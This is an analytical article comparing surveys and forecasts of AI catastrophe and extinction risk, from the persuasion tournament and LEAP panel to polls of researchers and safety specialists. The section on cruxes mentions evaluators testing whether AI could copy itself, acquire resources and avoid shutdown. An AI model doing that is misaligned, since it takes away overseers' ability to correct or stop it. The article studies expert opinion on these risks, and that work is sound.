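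The paper concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". It also says the results fit the view of AI as a "normal technology". But a survey of worries can't establish how large the risks are. Most homeowners insure against fire, for example, though few would name it as their biggest worry.

AI Impacts, for its part, criticises the UCL survey's methods, and contrasts its 4% response rate with the 15% for its own 2023 survey. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The difference comes from whom they count:

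- 7,595 people started the survey (7.6% of those invited)
- 5,318 finished it (5.3%)
- 4,260 were in the analysis (4.3%)

In the AI Impacts survey, the share who reached the end was 14%, so the fairest comparison is probably 14% with UCL's 5.3%, which is still a large gap. AI Impacts paid its respondents and UCL didn't, which may explain much of the difference.

AI Impacts also complained that the UCL team chose its population in a non-transparent way, and that about 20% of completed surveys were missing from the analysis. The 2026 paper addresses the first complaint by describing the arXiv sample, and gives the consent rule as the reason for leaving people out. It doesn't resolve a third complaint, about self-selection, which it acknowledges probably occurred but doesn't measure. AI Impacts, by comparison, checked its own respondents against people who hadn't replied.

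This could have raised or lowered the 3.4% figure. But for the true figure to be 10%, non-participants would have to name existential risk about three times as often as participants did. That is possible, but it would take a much stronger bias than anyone has shown.

### Other surveys of attitudes

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to experts and the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at at least one of 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences were about ethics or social science, and AI Impacts has largely missed researchers in those fields.

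| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in that time | 20% | 35% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in that time | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

In Pew's survey, as in UCL's, experts and the public disagree about AI's benefits and mostly agree about false information. Pew's 20% for "major harm" is far above UCL's 3.4%. Major harm needn't mean extinction, and people are also much more likely to agree with a danger a pollster describes than to bring it up themselves. The experts' overall optimism depends on who is in the sample, and Pew didn't weight their answers. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women.

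In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed US-based scientists who had published on AI. Of the 29,655 people contacted, 2,352 (about 8%) completed at least four-fifths of the questionnaire. To check for non-response bias, Bao compared people who replied at once with those who needed reminders and found no significant differences in age, gender or job title.

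Bao and two colleagues later used this survey to sort people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the scientists were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. This helps in interpreting UCL's 87%, because someone who thinks the benefits balance the risks may still think the risks are very large.

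The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its own community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. In the questions on ethics and safety, 75% picked misinformation as a pressing challenge, ahead of privacy at 59%, and 56% thought researchers working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate more. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of AAAI's respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

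All these answers predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. Bao's are from March and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and Pew's are from August to October 2024. The UCL survey closed on 22 July 2024, twenty months before the full paper appeared. Its respondents were more likely to worry about existential risk if they thought AGI was inevitable, so the 3.4% figure may well have risen if more of them now think so because of recent progress. The AAAI answer about scaling is probably the most out of date, because it concerned the AI methods of the time.

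## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its accuracy record

From June to October 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued with people who disagreed, and the organisers paid bonuses for doing this well. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which is far more work than answering a questionnaire.

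The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up its biological forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. Some other accounts swap the two numbers. The superforecasters had either received that label in a 2015 study or done best in later short-range tournaments. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in long-run risks to humanity in general. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks.

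### Stages and rewards

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and forecast again.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides debated and revised their forecasts.
4. Participants submitted their final forecasts.

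Each team also wrote up the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and its members' remaining disagreements.

Rewarding people for accurate forecasts of extinction is hard. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly, partly because feedback is so slow. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked against the outcome until 2100, and if humanity is extinct by then, no forecaster can be rewarded. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written reasoning.

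Under this system, someone who thought extinction 30% likely could say so without penalty, as long as they correctly predicted that most people would give much lower figures. But it rewards people for knowing each other's opinions rather than for knowing about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source, which may mean the lower estimates are more accurate. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

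### What they forecast

These are the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The general existential-risk experts gave an even higher median estimate, 4.75% by 2100. For an AI-caused global catastrophe by the same date, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

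The tournament's published confidence intervals show how precisely the sample estimates each group's median, not how unsure each person was or how much people in the same group disagreed. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about five times the bottom for the general existential-risk experts. But on AI extinction by 2100, the highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

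The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the 3% comes from 32 or fewer people who were unusually interested in the subject. It is still in line with the 5% that AI Impacts got from a much larger group, using a wider definition and no deadline.

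Much of the debate was about how AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. People with higher forecasts mentioned engineered pathogens and AI's rapid progress over the previous decade. Sceptics replied that AI enthusiasts had made bold predictions before, and that existing methods might never produce AGI.

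Despite these disagreements, when participants had to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the debate changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and get them to agree on good predictions. They didn't agree, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This was despite the organisers paying participants to be persuasive.

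Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

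The first of these observations isn't strong evidence of bias. Anyone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable future systems should give ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. Participants' overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence, since the organisers could measure those errors.

Several participants gave more mundane explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They wrote that they had run out of energy, that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions, or that feedback took more than a week to arrive. By the time the two sides met, they had already been working for months. The dropout rate was 51% among experts, compared with 19% among superforecasters. Participants also had 59 questions to debate, so AI extinction received only a fraction of their attention.

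### The "1-in-X" experiment

The institute also surveyed educated members of the public. When it asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

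The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone may write 5% to mean "very unlikely". *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes this plausible. But a list of freak accidents could also pull answers down too far. The public doesn't necessarily believe the risk is 1 in 15 million, and most people may have no stable number in mind.

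An institute employee, speaking personally, expected the format to affect experts' answers less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even an effect of three orders of magnitude, rather than six, would turn 3% into 0.003%.

The tournament's forecasts give some reason to think the effect on its experts was limited. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, so many of them were willing to give very small percentages for events they thought very unlikely. Their 3% for 2100 therefore probably wasn't just the smallest number that came to mind, though it could still be several times higher than what they believed. This reasoning doesn't apply to the AI Impacts respondents, who answered quickly and weren't asked about extinction by 2030.

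In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low. He thinks they are still useful for comparing groups. That seems right for the tournament, where everyone answered in the same format, although the format may have affected experts more than superforecasters.

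### A smaller group and a longer argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had failed to agree because they hadn't engaged properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tested this through an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts). The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

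The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which meant a tiny population or economy for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
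|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 hours didn't.

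The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. If $D$ is the disaster and $C$ is the event in the crux question, a consistent forecaster's probability today has to be an average of the two probabilities they might hold later:

$$P(D) = P(C)\,P(D \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(D \mid \neg C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who starts with a 25% estimate of the risk of disaster and thinks the event in question has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%, so the larger change is the less likely one. By the project's measure, a question like this is 5–10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the disaster happens. At least half of the participants in each group had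 a question that informative, but none of the questions came close to settling whether the disaster will happen.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and said such a finding would raise their probability of disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

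Measuring changes of opinion in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they are, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point but a tenfold increase. A sceptic who made that change would still be far below 20%.

Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to involve alignment research, and a year-long war between major powers would also have changed their forecasts a lot. New lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power mattered more to the sceptics. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes for either side.

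The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI. However, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

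Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics mainly expect things to go wrong later. Timing is clearly a large part of the disagreement, but some of the agreement on the thousand-year question may come from its inclusion of milder outcomes than the 2100 question, such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups differed in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

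### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The main reason to trust superforecasters is their record. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that people who reached the top 2% in that earlier project typically stayed there, so their success wasn't just luck. But the project's questions usually concerned events no more than two years ahead.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, out of the 172 the institute now counts (presumably treating different dates and parts as separate questions). Four of them were about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

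| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' knowledge helped on these four questions, though they also thought AI was unlikely to win an Olympiad gold so soon.

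Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

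The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy. But individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which involved rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple methods do well on such questions but would be of little use for predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

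### Does accuracy favour either side?

The institute sorted participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and long-run risk were close to zero, so the results don't favor either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk or the experts' 3%.

This weakens the superforecasters' claim that a good record on short-term questions makes them better judges of extinction risk. It also weakens the experts' claim, because knowing more about a field didn't make them more accurate overall, and the most accurate short-term forecasters weren't especially worried. But with only 38 questions, a weak relationship between accuracy and risk estimates could easily have gone unnoticed, so the results don't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally good estimates.

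Even a stronger relationship might not have settled much, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Most of the results so far therefore couldn't have favoured one side by much.

The experts could reasonably argue that the four AI questions matter more here than hydrogen prices, since many superforecasters doubted that AI would become powerful soon, and that doubt now looks much less justified. But the four questions cover the same few years of progress, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. They also test forecasts of what AI can do, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

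A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' extinction forecasts depended on slow AI progress. Those who answered it gave a median forecast of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Their forecast rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrived by 2070, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two figures in each pair aren't exactly comparable, because the second question asked about "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. Faster progress would therefore make the superforecasters several times more worried, but still less worried than the experts.

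All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the institute's later monthly panel has collected newer ones. The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and the experts at 9%.

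## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of catastrophe

The persuasion tournament recorded what people thought in 2022. In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people five or six questions roughly every month and is due to continue for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

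The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, or "waves":

- 119 AI policy researchers, many from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND
- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 are professors
- 76 people in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
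- 68 economists, of whom 54 are professors

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would likely consult, so the panel isn't a random sample of any field. Its main recruitment lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) had taken part by the first report. Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied.

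Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring about the first three waves, which mostly asked about AI's progress and uses. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, which ties to effective altruism are likely to affect more.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents answer many of the panel's questions on the assumption that AI progress by the end of 2030 has been slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

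| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
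| Cars | Not fully self-driving | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Make coffee in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

AI progress could match the rapid scenario in programming but the slow one in robotics, so the institute tells respondents to judge which scenario fits best overall.

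### The Wave 9 forecasts

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert forecasts of an AI-caused global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years:

| Deadline | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow column still allows for powerful AI later this century, because the scenarios only run to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in Wave 8, a few weeks earlier, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it around 2050. So the experts seem to think that powerful AI is much less dangerous if it comes later. Their written reasons support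 this reading, since optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

The fivefold difference reflects more than the speed of progress. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and a forecaster's 10% includes those possibilities. A policy that slowed AI down could therefore reduce the risk by more or less than these figures imply.

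If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some of the disagreement about this share may come from how respondents classify catastrophes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one forecaster might call the result an AI catastrophe and another a biological one, even though the question was limited to catastrophes "directly caused" by AI.

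The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even when assuming rapid progress. Recruitment may explain much of the difference, since the tournament found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk.

Experts and superforecasters thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by accidents with military systems or their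 use in conflict.

A disaster of this size might make a global catastrophe less likely. Some forecasters expected warning events to push governments to adopt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others were less confident, and this was one of the main disagreements in the forecasters' written explanations.

Some other Wave 9 forecasts will be much easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects that figure to be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic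 had already released them.

### From conditional risk to overall risk

Neither 2% nor 10% is the panel's estimate of the risk we actually face. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to weight the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rapid progress has a 25% chance, moderate progress 40% and slow progress 35%. The institute's summary gives median risks for the slow and rapid scenarios only, so call the moderate figure $m$. The overall risk by 2100 is then:

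$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.40 \times m + 0.35 \times 2\% = 3.2\% + 0.4m$$

If moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress, $m$ is 2% and the overall risk is 4.0%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, $m$ is 10% and the overall risk is 7.2%. If $m$ is 5%, the overall risk is 5.2%.

The weights matter at least as much as $m$. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, moderate 30% and slow 10% would get between 6.8% and 9.2%. There is some case for giving rapid progress more weight, because by May 2026 AI could already complete software tasks almost as long as the median expert expected for the end of the year. This is little evidence about household robots, but it makes slow progress in programming seem less likely.

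There is also a problem with using medians in this calculation. Each person's overall estimate should equal the weighted average of their estimates for the separate scenarios, but the medians of a group needn't fit together in this way. Here are three imaginary experts, with only two scenarios to keep the arithmetic short:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
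|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6.0% |
| Expert B | 20% | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |
| Expert C | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 6.0% |

Combining the three medians in the same way gives 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%, which is lower than any of the experts' own estimates. The range of 4.0% to 7.2% could be too low or too high for the same reason. The proper method is to calculate each respondent's overall risk and then take the median, which requires everyone's probabilities for the scenarios as well as for the catastrophe.

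Even agreement on the weights might not bring experts much closer together. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it would arrive.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report seemed to give actual probabilities. It put the average expert's forecast at a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the public gave it 26%.

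But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), compared this to an election, in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

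The forum writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The report's main text treated the answers as the chance that progress would be rapid, while a footnote described them as the chance that panellists would choose "rapid". Neither description matched the question panellists were asked, and even someone who reasons perfectly could give very different answers depending on which question was asked.

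To adapt titotal's example, imagine an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is:

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

The institute scored answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 36%, not the 23% she believes. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

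The calculation also works in reverse. If a respondent with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. We can't conclude that the experts' real figure was 4%, because many of them may have misread the question and given their own probability. At least one superforecaster has said that he did. Others probably did too, since the description of the scenarios ran to several pages and didn't repeat the question at the end. The worked example uses illustrative weights because the published 23% and 28% can't safely be used for this purpose.

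The institute corrected the report after titotal wrote to it. The new text says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI is closest to the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its online announcement in November 2025.

The institute defended the question itself, with some justification. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the rest of the report. But a question that can be scored isn't much use for finding out what experts believe if nobody can infer their beliefs from their answers. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a question that can be scored,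 which would have avoided the problem but made the survey slightly longer.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose. The correction doesn't address this. Offering that scenario as the slowest case may also have made fast progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the level it describes. The institute would need to try a different set of scenarios to find out how much the choice of scenarios affected the forecasts.

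Wave 9 avoids the voting problem, because it has respondents assume a scenario instead of predicting how the panel will judge it.

### How views moved in nine months

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

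The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Mean level, Wave 1 | Mean level, Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' forecasts rose about twice as much as the experts' and nearly reached the same level. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than one level, and 11% falling by more than one. Because the comparison uses the same people, newcomers can't explain the increase, though people who stay on a panel for nine months may follow AI more closely than those who leave.

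This is a modest change for nine months of fast progress. On one measure, AI nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast within weeks. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. When Wave 8 opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

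The importance scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so the increase doesn't show that panellists became more worried about catastrophe. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### What rapid progress might bring

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

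| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected rapid AI progress to more than double economic growth in rich countries, with less change in poorer ones. But they doubted it would make people more satisfied with their lives. The world average for life satisfaction is 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Many forecasters pointed out that the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had hardly changed this average. Others thought the wealth from AI would not be widely shared, or that people might lose their sense of purpose.

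The forecast of a 95-year life expectancy is consistent with the 10% chance of catastrophe. The forecast is a median, and a one-in-ten disaster at the bottom of the range of outcomes hardly moves it. An expert can expect people to live ten years longer and still see a 10% chance that more than 800 million of them will die within five years.

Some of the gains and losses can be roughly compared by counting deaths. Going from slow to rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the added risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would also prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050, or some 57 million over fifty years if the gap stayed the same. These totals are close, but they leave out every other medical benefit and the possibility of a catastrophe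 that kills far more than a tenth of humanity, either of which could easily be larger than everything counted here.

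## Surveys of AI safety specialists and the effect of who is asked

LEAP's organisers checked whether panellists with ties to effective altruism were distorting its results. Some other surveys deliberately ask people who work on AI risk, and these people give much higher probabilities of disaster than most AI researchers do. They may be more worried because they know the subject better, or they may have chosen it because they were already worried.

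### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, equal to the median among the published AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

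The two surveys' questions differ, though. The summit question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count too. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence.

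The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of this by 2033. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of manual jobs. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

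These figures cover only invited guests who took the survey and did not keep their answers private. The organisers wrote that the sample probably leans towards people who already think the risks deserve dedicated work. One critic complained of an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their views, have them read memos by the community's central figures, then poll them and present the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted the point about shared views, but replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. They were mainly arguing about another result, that 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but the criticism of the guest list applies equally to the 25% figure.

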